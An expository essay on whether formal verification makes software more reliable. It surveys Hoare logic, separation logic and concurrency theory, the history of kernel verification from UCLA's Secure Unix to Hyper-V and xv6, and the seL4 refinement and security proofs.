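# Whether better formal foundations make software more reliable: the evidence from verified software projects

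## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program does what a precise description requires. Most programmers instead test their programs by running them on chosen inputs and checking the results. Testing finds many faults, but almost every useful program accepts more inputs than anyone could try, so some faults reach users. Since the 1960s, some computer scientists have argued that software would fail less if programming had better formal foundations, that is, a better mathematical account of what programs mean and better logics for reasoning about them.

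In the classic version of the argument, the British computer scientist Tony Hoare (1969) called programming "an exact science" because deduction from a program's text alone can in principle reveal every consequence of running it. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra urged programmers to develop each program together with its proof in his Turing Award lecture, *The Humble Programmer* (1972).

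### Two meanings of "better foundations"

The phrase can mean two different things, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

Better formal foundations can mean better theory. *Formal Verification Has Become Essential*, an essay from the American verification company Galois, takes this view. Researchers have built dozens of incompatible formal models of C, of computer memory and of concurrency, so a proof done in one framework is often useless in another. Galois wants them to finish a single shared semantics for every major language. A semantics is a mathematical definition of what each construct in a language does. Specialists would do this work, and ordinary programmers might benefit from it without hearing of it.

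Better formal foundations can also mean that more programmers understand the existing theory. Dongol, Dubois and colleagues (2024) argue for a modest version of this in *On Formal Methods Thinking in Computer Science Education*. They think everyday programmers need the practice of formal methods but can leave the theory to others, much as a baseball outfielder can catch a fly ball without trigonometry by standing where its upward speed looks constant. At the most basic level, students write in plain English what is true at each point in a program (say, that the list is in order up to position 5), whereas most beginners write what the last line did. Carroll Morgan, one of the co-authors, recommends starting with first-year students and no formal logic, and writes that "the benefit is huge" in the slides *Suggestions for teaching "formal" methods* (2026).

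Hoare recalled in *Retrospective* (2009) that he had hoped to find axioms that working programmers could use to get their own programs right. That would have improved both formal foundations and everyday programming, but either can improve without the other. A dozen specialists can prove an operating system correct without changing how millions of programmers work, and students can learn to write better code from ideas that have not changed since 1969.

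### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the argument needs four things to be true:

1. Better theory makes it possible to prove real programs correct, and not just textbook ones.
2. Programs that people have proved correct fail less than they otherwise would.
3. Someone can bear the cost.
4. What the provers learn spreads into ordinary coding, where nobody proves anything.

One of these claims could be true without the other. The ideas behind proofs could improve everyday code even if proofs themselves always cost too much, and the software in a pacemaker might still warrant a proof even if those ideas never spread.

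The possibility of proving real programs is the least disputed of the four. Kathleen Fisher, who managed a US military research programme on hack-resistant vehicles, explained what had changed in a talk abstract on the site of Code Sync, a conference organiser. She credited specialised logics for low-level code, better proof tools and more automation, but also faster processors and the decision to write code and proof side by side, so theory was only part of her explanation. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in AI at Stanford, said that computer scientists could verify only narrow requirements, such as a number staying within a range, and lacked the mathematics to specify complicated ones about the wider world, according to the notes in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Jacob Steinhardt, August 19, 2015* (2015). That overstates the limits in 2015, since a team had by then proved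 the full behaviour of the seL4 kernel, the core of a small operating system, but he was right that specifying requirements about the wider world is difficult.

Benjamin Pierce, who studies programming languages at the University of Pennsylvania, has estimated how much proofs improve a system's security. He gave his figures in *Benjamin Pierce on clean-slate security architectures* (Muehlhauser, 2014), one of a group of interviews on high-assurance software published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation concerned with the safety of advanced AI. If a well-engineered but unverified system scores 1 for security, Pierce said, a fully verified operating system scores 8, and a system with proofs about models of its core and random testing of larger parts might score 4. These figures are only the gut guess his interviewer asked for. Ron Jeffries, a founder of Extreme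 Programming, a method of software development that relies heavily on tests, rejects the contrast between proof and testing. He argues that nothing, including proof, gives complete certainty, and that testing can also reduce errors to whatever level one is prepared to pay for.

Even some supporters of formal methods concede that cost limits their use. In *Robert Constable on correct-by-construction programming* (Muehlhauser 2014), Constable, whose group at Cornell built one of the early proof tools, predicted that the methods would stay too expensive for wide use in industry. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that for most systems, the expected cost of the bugs is lower than the expected cost of the proofs that would remove them, partly because users rather than developers suffer the bugs. He nonetheless expects AI to make proofs cheap enough for mainstream use. Yaron Minsky of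 the trading firm Jane Street had told people for 25 years that the firm had no interest in formal methods. In 2026 he announced that it was hiring a formal methods team because AI coding agents had changed both the costs and the benefits.

Advocates of the last premise, about habits, differ on how those habits spread. Constable and Minsky both point to type systems, the rules a compiler uses to reject programs that mix up kinds of data. Programmers who would never write a proof use these every day. Hillel Wayne, who teaches formal methods to working engineers, thinks people can borrow the way of looking without the mathematics. In *How to find bugs in systems that don't exist*, Wayne (2026) writes that doing formal methods takes time, but applying their heuristics informally can be fast. Hoare himself complicated matters in a 1996 paper, where he asked how software had become so reliable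 without proof.

### Specifications, proofs and one line of C

A specification is a precise statement of what a program must do, and people judge the program against it. Pierce's file synchroniser, Unison, which keeps two copies of a set of files in step, began with one. When a run ends, every part of the two copies must be either up to date or unchanged since the run started. A run can end at any moment, because the user may kill it or the network may drop, so the condition must hold at every moment. This makes it an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step of the program preserves. To preserve it, Pierce and his colleagues had to write a good deal of extra code, for example to hold data in temporary locations until the program could move it into position in one step. Pierce told Muehlhauser that going back later to find every place that needed such code would have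 been close to impossible.

Formal verification means proving that a program meets its specification for every input and state that the specification covers. How this differs from testing is easiest to see in an example from *seL4*, the paper in which the kernel's verifiers described their work:

`if (x < y) z = x/y else z = y/x`

All three variables are ordinary C integers, so division throws away the remainder. The table shows six pairs of inputs on a machine with 32-bit integers.

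| x | y | Is x < y? | Division | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | no | 2 / 4 | 0 |
| 8 | 16 | yes | 8 / 16 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | no | −1 / 0 | division by zero |
| −1 | 0 | yes | −1 / 0 | division by zero |
| −2,147,483,648 | −1 | yes | −2,147,483,648 / −1 | overflow |
| −1 | −2,147,483,648 | no | −2,147,483,648 / −1 | overflow |

The tests in the top two rows run every line and take both branches, so a test coverage tool would report 100%. The paper then gives the two pairs that divide by zero. The overflows are another fault. The true quotient is 2,147,483,648, one more than the largest number a signed 32-bit integer can hold, and the C standard leaves the outcome undefined.

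As *seL4* acknowledges, any competent tester will eventually try zero. Testing pairs at random is less likely to find a failure, because only 2³² + 3 of the 2⁶⁴ possible pairs fail, or about one in four billion. Wayne notes in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* that testing every input does amount to a proof when a function has finitely many inputs, but testing every pair here would take about 585 years at a billion pairs a second.

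In a proof, the verifier must show at each division that the divisor is not zero and that the quotient does not overflow, using only what is known at that point. In the first branch the only known fact is that x < y, which doesn't imply that y is not zero, so the proof fails at the division that contains the bug. If the programmer then requires both inputs to be positive, neither divisor can be zero, and dividing one positive integer by another cannot overflow. This proof takes a few lines and covers more than four billion billion pairs of inputs.

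Whether the program is now correct depends on what its author wanted. With positive inputs, it sets z to 1 when x and y are equal and to 0 otherwise. If the author wanted the ratio of the smaller number to the larger, the code is useless, and a proof that it never crashes would not reveal this. Functional correctness is the stronger property that a program does everything its specification says and nothing the specification forbids, so it is only as good as the specification. In a conversation that MIRI (2014) paraphrased, Steinhardt said that researchers were already fairly good at proving that programs meet formal requirements, and that finding requirements that match what people want was much harder. Testers face the same difficulty. Dongol and colleagues note that someone who runs a program to learn an answer may have no independent way to tell whether the answer is right.

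People write large proofs in a proof assistant, such as Isabelle/HOL, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean, which is software that checks every step mechanically. At least until recently, a human had to supply most of the ideas. The proof also needs a semantics for the programming language, and small choices there matter. For example, in Isabelle/HOL's arithmetic, any integer divided by zero is zero, by convention. Translating C's division directly into that arithmetic would remove a division-by-zero bug from the proof but leave it in the program. The seL4 verifiers avoided this by generating a separate condition to prove for each restriction in the C standard.

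Refinement lets people build a large proof in stages. A detailed program refines a more abstract description if the description allows everything the program can do. For example, a booking system's specification might require it to give the customer a free seat, without fixing which one. A program that always gives out the lowest-numbered free seat refines this specification, but one that sometimes gives out an occupied seat does not. If the program refines a detailed design, and the design refines the specification, then the program refines the specification.

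A proof's trusted computing base is everything the proof assumes without proving, including the model of the hardware, the proof checker and the specification itself. (Security engineers use the term more narrowly, for the parts of a system that can bypass its security.) Pierce's scale stopped at 8 because such assumptions can fail. An attacker with physical access and a hair dryer can make a processor malfunction, and then a theorem that assumes the processor works correctly no longer applies.

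### What would count as evidence

The easiest evidence to collect is a count of the bugs people find while proving a program correct. In the last stage of their proof, the seL4 verifiers found 160 bugs, only 16 of which had also been found through testing, early use or automatic code analysis. Such a count shows that proving exposes bugs, but not that other methods would have missed them. A fair comparison would have the same people spend the same years on testing, and hardly anyone has done this.

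Bugs that testers find in software that already has a proof are stronger evidence, especially when outsiders run the same test tool on verified and unverified products, as they did with the C compiler CompCert. Finding no bugs means little unless the testers searched thoroughly. A bug in the proved code itself would count heavily against the claim that proof works, while a bug in an assumption shows only that the guarantee did not cover it. For this reason, the seL4 project still tests its kernel, checking hardware behaviour that the proof assumes, configurations that nobody has verified, and whether the specification matches what people expect.

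The claim is ultimately about failures in use, which are difficult to interpret. Gerwin Klein, who led the seL4 verification, reminded Muehlhauser that even a perfect program stops working if its hardware overheats or is destroyed. The count should therefore include only failures that trace back to software. It should also allow for how much the product is used, since a product that few people run may have no recorded failures for that reason alone. Use also exposes software to conditions that no proof models. The blog Logical Hacking (2016) gives the example of a passenger choosing between an aircraft with a formal correctness proof but no completed test flight and one with a thousand successful flights. Most people would rightly choose the second. Wayne tentatively describes a trade-off between breadth and fidelity, in which checking a specification covers every behaviour of an abstraction,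 while tests cover a sample of the real system's behaviours.

Even a large difference in failures between verified and unverified projects would not show that verification caused it, because verified projects also differ in other ways, including who writes them and how small the programs are. Kleppmann guesses that perhaps a few hundred people in the world can write proofs of the seL4 kind, and a team drawn from them would probably write better code than average without any proof. By Klein's figures, seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C and Linux a few million, so if both had one bug in every thousand lines, seL4 would have ten and Linux thousands. Comparing bugs per line removes only part of the problem, because the designers of a small kernel move device drivers and file systems out of it, and bugs in those are not counted against the kernel.

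Simply comparing verified with unverified software cannot show how much of any gain in reliability comes from the proof, because people who intend to prove a program correct also design it differently. Klein says that planning for proof led his team to better and more elegant designs. Pierce gives much of the credit to the specification, because writing one makes somebody "sit down and think carefully", though he adds that the proof brings significant further value by exposing mistakes in the specification. If most of the gain came from careful thinking, programmers could get most of it without proofs, which would favour teaching over new theory.

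Researchers saw these problems early but made little progress on them. Pfleeger and Hatton (1997) warned in *Investigating the influence of formal methods* that people tend to think about evaluation only after they have used a new method, when careful measurement is difficult or impossible. In *Comments on Formal Methods Application*, Daniel Berry and Walter Tichy called the results of that case study inconclusive and rigorous evaluation of formal methods scarce. Comparing the proved and unproved parts of a single product helps because the same team wrote both, but teams rarely choose at random which parts to prove. An experiment that assigned some teams to prove and others to test would be better still, but verifying one kernel can take specialists years, and few funders will pay for enough teams to produce meaningful results.

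## How better theory made proofs about real programs possible

Many program proofs still use the Hoare triple, which Hoare introduced in 1969. The triple, now written `{P} C {Q}`, means that if the condition P is true before the program C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards. Hoare gave a rule for each construct of a small language, so that people could prove a triple for a whole program from triples for its parts. His language had no pointers or concurrency. An operating-system kernel uses pointers throughout and may run on several processor cores at once, so researchers repeatedly used kernels to test how much the theory could handle.

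### A proof of two lines

Hoare's rule for assignment is

`{Q[e/x]} x := e {Q}`

Here `x := e` gives the variable x the value of e, and `Q[e/x]` is the condition Q with e in place of x. Whatever was true of e before the assignment is true of x after it. People usually apply the rule backwards, starting from the condition they want at the end and working out what must hold at the start.

Suppose a shop sells everything for 3 euros, and its till runs two lines at each sale:

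```
total := total + 3
count := count + 1
```

The till should preserve the invariant total = 3 × count. Start with the last line. Replacing count with count + 1 in the invariant gives total = 3 × (count + 1), so this must hold between the two lines. Replacing total with total + 3 in that condition gives total + 3 = 3 × (count + 1), which must hold at the start. Multiply out, subtract 3 from each side, and what remains is total = 3 × count, the invariant itself. If the invariant holds before a sale, it therefore holds after it, whatever the numbers are. (In C, a verifier would also have to show that neither addition overflows.)

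The invariant is false between the two lines. That does no harm here, but it would if another program could read the total at that moment.

### Pointers and separation logic

The assignment rule goes wrong once programs use pointers, which are variables that hold the address of a memory cell. In C, `*p` stands for the cell whose address is in p. Take this program:

```
*p := 1
*q := 2
```

Treating `*p` and `*q` as ordinary variables can lead to a false proof. Suppose a program runs `*p = 1;` and then `*q = 2;`, and somebody wants to prove that `*p` equals 1 at the end. They work backwards from that condition, replacing each assigned variable with its new value. The second line leaves the condition unchanged, because `*q` does not occur in it. The first line turns it into 1 = 1, which is always true, so the program seems to end with `*p` equal to 1 from any starting state. But if `p` and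 `q` hold the same address, the second line overwrites the value written by the first, and the cell ends up containing 2.

Adding the condition p ≠ q repairs this proof. But twenty pointers require 190 such conditions, and a linked list can have any number of cells. Another difficulty is what logicians call the frame problem: a triple may describe what a piece of code changes, but it is hard to capture everything the code leaves unchanged (Tuch 2009). If the calling program also uses a third pointer r, which the triple does not mention, the triple doesn't establish anything about the value at r after the call.

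John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed separation logic around 2000 to deal with both problems. In this logic, `p ↦ 1` describes a piece of memory consisting of one cell, with address p and contents 1. The formula `P ∗ R` means that memory divides into two pieces that do not overlap, with P true of one and R true of the other. (This star has nothing to do with the star in C.) The frame rule then allows a verifier to go from

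`{P} C {Q}`

to

`{P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}`

as long as C does not assign to any variable that R mentions. The step is sound because a triple in separation logic also guarantees that C touches no existing memory outside the piece that P describes.

Now return to the second line of the example. The rule for writing to memory gives `{q ↦ ?} *q := 2 {q ↦ 2}`, where the question mark stands for any contents. Taking `p ↦ 1` as R, the frame rule gives

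`{q ↦ ? ∗ p ↦ 1} *q := 2 {q ↦ 2 ∗ p ↦ 1}`

If p and q are the same address, the condition on the left cannot hold, because one cell cannot lie in two non-overlapping pieces. A verifier must therefore show that the cells are separate before concluding that `*p` is still 1, so the false proof fails. The third pointer r is not a problem either, because R can include its cell and anything else the caller cares about.

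### Programs that share memory

Programs that run at the same time can interfere with each other even if each is correct on its own. Suppose two cores both run `count++`, which can compile to three instructions: load the count, add one, and store the result. If the count is 5 and both cores load it before either stores, both store 6 and one increment is lost. A verifier could in principle examine every order in which the instructions might run, but the number of orders grows quickly, from 20 for two sequences of three instructions to 184,756 for two sequences of ten.

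Concurrent separation logic makes this enumeration unnecessary by tracking who owns each piece of memory. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, illustrate it with a function that acquires a lock, adds one to a shared counter and releases the lock. While the lock is free, the counter belongs to the lock. The specification of `acquire` gives the caller ownership of the counter along with the lock, and the specification of `release` requires the caller to give it back. In between, no other core's proof can own the counter, so the verifier can reason about `count++` as if the machine had only one core. A general theorem then extends the result to every possible order of instructions, provided that the proofs of all the other code follow the same rules.

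Kaashoek and Zeldovich work in Iris, a framework for concurrent separation logic inside the proof assistant Rocq. Iris lets users define their own kinds of ownership. For example, every core can hold a read-only share of the kernel's code at the same time. A share is enough to fetch an instruction but not to overwrite one, so nobody can complete a proof of code that writes over the kernel.

Without such a logic, people have to improvise. In a thread on the seL4 forum, *Reasoning about a sequentially-verified C component inside an seL4 partition*, a developer at the company Kry10 describes one workaround for tools that can analyze only one program at a time. The person writing the proof inserts calls to imaginary functions that scramble the shared memory wherever another program might change it. The developer warns that this is error-prone, because it requires finding every such place. Kry10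 is using Iris to build its own proofs about programs that run on seL4.

### Processors that a proof assistant can read

A proof about C code usually assumes that the compiler and the processor behave as the verifier expects. Processor manuals are a weak basis for the assumption about the processor. In *Theory of Multi Core Hypervisor Verification*, Cohen, Paul and Schmaltz complain that manufacturers deliberately leave details vague so they can change later chips, and share some details only with their most important customers under non-disclosure agreements.

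For some processors, verifiers can now use a formal definition instead. Researchers at Cambridge wrote one for ARM processors and tested it extensively against real chips. The seL4 team later used it to check the kernel's compiled code. Sail is a language designed for writing such definitions. RISC-V International, which maintains the open RISC-V instruction set, has adopted a definition written in Sail. A tool translates that definition into Rocq.

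With this definition, Kaashoek and Zeldovich could prove theorems about the compiled bytes of the xv6 kernel, a small teaching version of Unix. They did not have to trust the compiler or decide what the C source means. The definition also covers events that C cannot describe, such as an interrupt arriving between two instructions, or the processor looking up a virtual address in a table that another core is changing.

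Working at this level required a different kind of specification. Hoare's triples describe code that finishes, but a processor keeps fetching instructions, and function returns are not built into how it runs. The specification of `acquire` therefore states that the processor can safely run forever from the start of `acquire`, as long as the caller proves that it can safely run forever from the point where `acquire` returns. This condition on the caller takes the place of a postcondition. Chaining such statements together gives a proof that the machine can run safely from the moment it is switched on.

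The Sail definition describes a single core, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to write their own models of shared memory, the disk and power failures, and their theorem depends on those models being right. They also found a bug in the Sail definition. A formal definition of a processor can be wrong, just as a program can, but many projects can use the same definition, and people working on any of them may find its mistakes.

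### Kernel verification from UCLA to Hyper-V

In the 1970s, a team at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) made one of the first serious attempts to verify a kernel. They described their system, Secure Unix, at several levels of detail, from an abstract model of access rights down to Pascal code, and set out to prove that each level refined the one above. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, report that the team finished 90% of the specification and 20% of the implementation proofs in five person-years. Writing the specifications was enough to expose significant security errors. The code proofs were so laborious that the team advised others to wait for better tools. Their tools could not handle pointers, so they wrote the kernel in a simplified Pascal without them.

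The UCLA system was also about ten times slower than ordinary Unix in some cases. Klein and colleagues attribute this to simplifications the UCLA team made for the proof. The team blamed a compiler that did no optimisation and slow switching between protected programs. If the team was right, the slowness is weak evidence that verification makes software slower.

The Provably Secure Operating System (PSOS), which the research institute SRI began in 1973, was more ambitious. Its designers planned 17 layers, the lowest six of them in new hardware, and wrote a precise specification for the modules in each. They carried out only a few illustrative proofs and never proved any substantial part of an implementation, so PSOS did not show whether people could prove real code correct. Other secure systems did borrow its design method.

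William Bevier completed the first proof of a kernel's implementation in the late 1980s. KIT, short for "kernel for isolated tasks", was about 320 lines of assembly code for an artificial but realistic machine. It switched between a fixed set of programs, passed one-word messages between them and handled input and output, but it had no virtual memory and could not start new programs. Bevier showed that machine-level code can be proved correct despite its messy detail. Keeping the kernel extremely small made the proof feasible on a 1980s computer, ten years before separation logic existed.

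Verisoft, a German project that ran from 2003 to 2007 with 14.8 million euros of public money, tried to prove a whole system correct, from the logic gates of the processor up to an email program. The researchers used their own processor and their own safe variant of C, for which they also verified a compiler. They did not finish every proof, but they did enough to show that people could connect proofs at all these levels. To make the proofs easier, they accepted a hundredfold loss of speed, so the system would probably have been too slow for most people to use.

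The successor project, Verisoft XT, tried to verify Hyper-V, Microsoft's commercial hypervisor, a program that lets several operating systems share one machine. Reid, in *Verifying the Microsoft Hyper-V hypervisor with VCC*, reports that it has 100,000 lines of C and 5,000 of assembly, with some data structures that several cores update without locks. Nobody had designed it for verification. Between 2007 and 2010, researchers from Microsoft and the project verified parts of it, including some of the trickiest, with VCC, an automatic verifier for concurrent C. Then, according to Klein and colleagues, they abandoned the full proof and demonstrated some of the techniques on a much simpler "baby hypervisor".

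Size must have been part of the trouble, but the people involved also describe a lack of theory. Cohen and colleagues write that when the project ended, nobody had an overall theory of why a multi-core hypervisor is correct, "even on paper". For example, VCC assumed that C code has a working stack and well-behaved memory, but the hypervisor sets these up itself, largely in C, so the researchers had to ask whether their reasoning was circular. In *The Semantics Stack of the Verisoft XT Project*, Baumann (2018) calls the main issue a "missing semantical underlay" and lists the missing pieces, which include theories of C code that interrupts can suspend, C mixed with assembly, and compilers for concurrent programs.

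Weak memory was another of them, and Baumann gives a small example. Two variables, x and y, start at 0, and two cores each run two steps:

| Core 1 | Core 2 |
|---|---|
| x := 1 | y := 1 |
| r1 := y | r2 := x |

If the steps take effect one at a time, r1 and r2 cannot both end up as 0, because whichever core reads last does so after the other core has written, and so reads a 1. On real processors, both can end up as 0. To save time, a core puts its writes in a queue, called a store buffer, and carries on, so both cores can read memory before either write has reached it. A proof that considers every order of the steps would therefore be wrong about what the program does on a real processor, even if it were valid in the logic.

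Programmers can prevent this with a fence, an instruction that makes the core empty its queue before continuing. Cohen and Norbert Schirmer proved that if a program always uses a fence between writing one shared variable and reading another, it behaves as though the queues did not exist. Once verifiers have checked that a program follows this rule, they can again reason about it one step at a time. By 2013, three years too late for the Hyper-V proof, Cohen and colleagues had worked out much of the other theory that the project had needed.

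### How much the theory contributed

The seL4 and CompCert proofs are the best-known successes, and neither relied much on the newest logics. Klein and colleagues describe the seL4 proof in terms of Hoare triples, invariants and refinement, all of which the UCLA team had also used. About 80% of the properties they proved about the design concern the preservation of invariants. They avoided most of the theory of concurrency by having the verified kernel run on one core with interrupts mostly off and check for waiting interrupts only at a few chosen points.

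The seL4 verifiers could have used separation logic, since Tuch, Klein and Norrish had built a version of it in Isabelle/HOL on top of a realistic model of C's memory. But the kernel-wide proof depends on global invariants. If the scheduler keeps its queue as a linked list, for example, the verifiers must show that no pointer operation anywhere in the kernel damages that list. Separation logic's frame rule is meant to save this kind of work, but it probably would have saved less here than in most programs because kernel data structures are so interconnected.

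The seL4 team needed an accurate semantics of C, and this was new. Their model treats memory as the machine does, as a function from addresses to bytes, and they derived the rules for types and pointers from that. *Mind the Gap*, by Winwood, Klein and colleagues, describes the framework that connected this model to the kernel's design. The UCLA team had nothing comparable, so they could not have proved anything about a kernel written in ordinary C.

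CompCert also depends mainly on semantics. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues in France defined the meaning of the source language, the machine language and each language in between. They proved, for each translation from one language to the next, that the steps of the translated program match those of the original. This method, called simulation, is closely related to refinement. So "better theory" explains rather little about these two projects if it means only new logics, but much more if it includes exact definitions of the languages and machines that people really use.

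However, the two teams' definitions are incompatible. *Using the Cambridge ARM Model to Verify the Concrete Machine Code*, a talk about the seL4 binary, lists four reasons. The projects differ on what counts as valid C, they treat pointers differently, CompCert's memory model is more abstract, and the proofs are in different proof assistants. CompCert can compile seL4 with minor changes, but nobody could simply join the two theorems. The seL4 team instead compared its own C model directly with the compiled code. This is an example of the duplication that Galois complains about.

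Tools and design probably deserve the rest of the credit. In 2005, Tuch, Klein and Heiser argued in *OS Verification -- Now!* that verifying a production-quality operating system had become feasible, citing maturing proof tools and the popularity of small, fast kernels. Hoare estimated that hardware and proof algorithms together improved roughly a trillion-fold between 1969 and 2009.

Persistence mattered too. The UCLA team completed a fifth of its implementation proofs in five person-years. At that rate, all of them would have taken about 25 person-years, even if we count all the team's effort as proof work. The seL4 proof took about 20. The comparison is crude, because the kernels, languages and standards of proof were different, but it suggests that thirty years of progress made it possible to prove a fast kernel in real C, with a machine checking every step, but did not dramatically reduce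 the effort.

Theory, tools and computers improved together, so no one can say exactly how much each contributed, but the extreme cases help. KIT shows that a small enough kernel could be verified with old theory and slow computers. The Hyper-V project had good tools and ample computing power, but these were not enough to verify a large concurrent program while the theory was incomplete. Redesigning such a program can remove some of the difficulty. In *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) split Linux's hypervisor into a small core and a large set of services that the core does not trust. They then proved security properties of the whole hypervisor by verifying only the core. Those properties fall short of functional correctness, but the proof covers a widely used hypervisor on multi-core hardware.

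The proof of the xv6 kernel is the strongest evidence that new logic helped. xv6 was not written for verification, and it runs on several cores with interrupts enabled in the kernel, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich could not avoid concurrency by design, as the seL4 team had. They credit concurrent separation logic with keeping the proof modular, and AI agents with working through the tedious details.

### Where the theory is still weak

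Memory models, the rules for which values a read may return when several cores share memory, remain a weak point. The xv6 theorem assumes that all cores see writes in a single order, but allows reads to happen early. The RISC-V standard lets chips reorder more operations, including two writes to different addresses, so the theorem does not cover every chip that meets the standard.

Programming languages are in a worse position, because their rules must also allow for compilers that rearrange code. Suppose x and y start at 0, one thread copies x into y, and another copies y into x. Both should stay at 0, but if the threads use the weakest kind of shared access in C++, called relaxed, the formal rules permit both to end up as 42. The first thread may read 42 because the second wrote it, and the second wrote it because it had read 42 from the first. A proof that relies on these rules alone therefore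 cannot show that x and y stay at 0. No known compiler or processor produces this result, and the C++ standard recommends that compilers avoid it. But it is hard to find a formal rule that excludes such circular results and still allows the rearrangements that compilers do make. Researchers have proposed several, but the standard has not adopted one. Kaashoek and Zeldovich avoided the problem by verifying machine code.

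## The seL4 kernel and what its proof shows

The seL4 kernel is a good place to test whether proving a real program correct makes it fail less, because its proof covers so much of it and its developers recorded the bugs they found. A team in Sydney finished the first proof on 29 July 2009 and released the code as open source exactly five years later, according to *10 Years seL4* (Heiser, 2019). Gernot Heiser, who led the research group, writes there that the proof showed the implementation to be "bug-free", which is true only if a bug means a difference between the verified C code and its specification.

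### What a microkernel does

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's privileged mode, where code can change any memory and control any device. A bad pointer in a text editor usually crashes only the editor, but one in the kernel can corrupt any program on the machine or give an attacker control of all of them.

Linux keeps device drivers, file systems and network code inside its kernel. A microkernel contains only the code that needs privileged mode, and everything else runs as ordinary programs. If a printer driver goes wrong, the hardware stops it from writing to memory that belongs to other programs. But programs must constantly send each other messages through the kernel, which made early microkernels slow. seL4 belongs to the L4 family of microkernels, whose designers made this messaging faster. seL4 had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly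 when the team verified it.

Programs on seL4 need a capability for almost everything they do. A capability is an unforgeable token that identifies an object, such as a page of memory, and the operations its holder may perform on it. For example, a program may hold a capability to send messages to the file server but none to read the file server's memory. Capabilities also control the memory the kernel uses for its own records. To create a thread, a program must supply a capability to some free memory, where the kernel stores the thread's record. The kernel therefore cannot run out of memory, even when a program does.

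### Three descriptions of one kernel

The team described the kernel at three levels of detail. The abstract specification, written in Isabelle/HOL, defines what every system call does, down to the binary format of its arguments, but not how the kernel does it. The executable specification adds the algorithms and data structures. The third level is the C code.

To get the executable specification, the kernel's designers wrote a prototype in Haskell, a functional programming language, and used a tool to translate it into Isabelle/HOL. They could connect the prototype to a simulated processor and run real programs on it before any C existed. They then rewrote it in C by hand, partly for speed and partly because Haskell programs need a runtime system much bigger than seL4. A mistake in either translation could not make the final theorem false, because the theorem relates the C code directly to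 the abstract specification, without using the Haskell prototype.

The scheduler, which decides which thread runs next, illustrates the difference between the levels:

| Level | How the kernel chooses the next thread |
|---|---|
| Abstract specification | Any runnable thread, or the idle thread |
| Executable specification | The first runnable thread in the queues, from the highest priority down, or the idle thread if there is none |
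| C code | The same search, using arrays, linked lists and packed bits |

The abstract specification of scheduling is surprisingly loose. It does not require urgent threads to run first. Even a kernel that always ran the idle thread, and so did no useful work, would satisfy it. The executable specification excludes such a kernel, and the team proved that the C code matches that specification too.

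To make the proof easier, the C programmers avoided `goto`, unions, calls through function pointers, and taking the address of a local variable. The last restriction was the biggest nuisance, since C programmers often use such addresses to return large results.

### How matching steps prove refinement

Each level is a state machine that changes state as the kernel handles system calls and interrupts. The machines are A (abstract), E (executable) and C. One machine refines another if the second can produce every sequence of user-visible states that the first can. *seL4* gives the main result as two theorems, that E refines A and that C refines E. It follows that C refines A.

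A kernel can run forever, so nobody can compare whole runs one at a time. The verifiers used forward simulation, which compares single steps. They defined a relation R between abstract states σ and concrete states s. R requires the user-visible parts to be equal and connects the internal parts, for example by pairing a linked list with the set of threads it represents. They then had to prove, for every possible step of the more concrete machine:

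If R(σ, s) and s → s′, then there is a σ′ such that σ → σ′ and R(σ′, s′).

The abstract machine can match whatever the concrete machine does next. If the two machines also start in related states, every run of the concrete machine has a matching abstract run, by induction on the number of steps.

In the scheduler example, the executable version picks thread t only after checking that t is runnable. Since R connects the two states, t is runnable in the abstract state too, so the abstract scheduler may pick it, and the new states match. If the search finds no runnable thread, the kernel runs the idle thread, which the abstract scheduler may always do.

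This argument is incomplete. To check whether thread t is runnable, the kernel follows a pointer from a queue to the thread's record. If the kernel has since reused that memory, the check reads unrelated data. The verifiers therefore also need an invariant that every pointer in a queue leads to a real thread record. They proved more than 150 invariants in all, which took most of the work in the first of the two refinement proofs.

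The hardest invariants concern deletion. Before the kernel reuses a region of memory, it must check that nothing still refers to an object there. Searching all of memory would take too long, so the kernel keeps a tree that records which capabilities came from which. The verifiers proved that every object in use has a capability somewhere, and that the capabilities to objects inside a region all descend from the region's own capability. So if the region's capability has no descendants, nothing in the region is in use. They also proved that whenever one object refers to another, the kernel can trace the reference back, which rules out stray pointers from elsewhere. The kernel can therefore make a single pointer comparison instead of searching the whole system.

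In seL4, ordinary programs decide who gets memory, and nobody has to prove that they decide sensibly. But the kernel creates, maps and deletes the objects, and the proof covers those operations. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) is therefore only half right when it describes memory management as outside the kernel and therefore outside the proof.

The proof also covers malicious programs. In the model, a user program can make arbitrary changes between system calls to any memory it can access, and can then call the kernel with any arguments. The verifiers showed that, if the proof's assumptions hold, even then the kernel never crashes, enters an infinite loop, follows a null pointer or writes past the end of an array.

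### Integrity and confidentiality

A functionally correct kernel can still do something dangerous if its specification permits it, so the team also proved two security properties of the abstract specification and used refinement to extend them to the C code. This took far less work than proving them directly for the C code.

Integrity means that a program cannot change data without permission. The verifiers defined permission using a policy that sorts everything in the system into groups and lists each group's rights over the others. If the rights in the current state stay within the policy, one kernel step changes only what the policy allows the running program to change. A second theorem, authority confinement, shows that the rights in the new state also stay within the policy, so the same reasoning applies to the next step. This theorem requires a sensible policy, in which untrusted groups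 cannot hand capabilities to each other. If a drone's policy gives its camera software no way to affect the autopilot's memory, no sequence of system calls by the camera software can change that memory.

Confidentiality means that a program cannot learn what it has no permission to read. This is harder to state, because nobody can tell from a single run whether information has leaked. The verifiers compared two runs whose starting states agree on everything that is allowed to influence a given program but can differ in anything else. After each step, the two states must still look the same to that program.

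Refinement does not automatically preserve this property. Klein and colleagues give a small example. Suppose a specification allows the kernel to set a public variable v1 to either 0 or 1, and the code does this:

`if (v2) v1 = 0; else v1 = 1;`

The code refines the specification, since 0 and 1 are both allowed, but anyone who reads v1 learns whether the secret variable v2 is zero. The team had to write a second version of the abstract specification without such visible choices and repair the correctness proof to fit it. The original scheduler's decisions could also reveal what other programs were doing, so the team had to change the kernel by adding a scheduler that gives each group of programs fixed turns.

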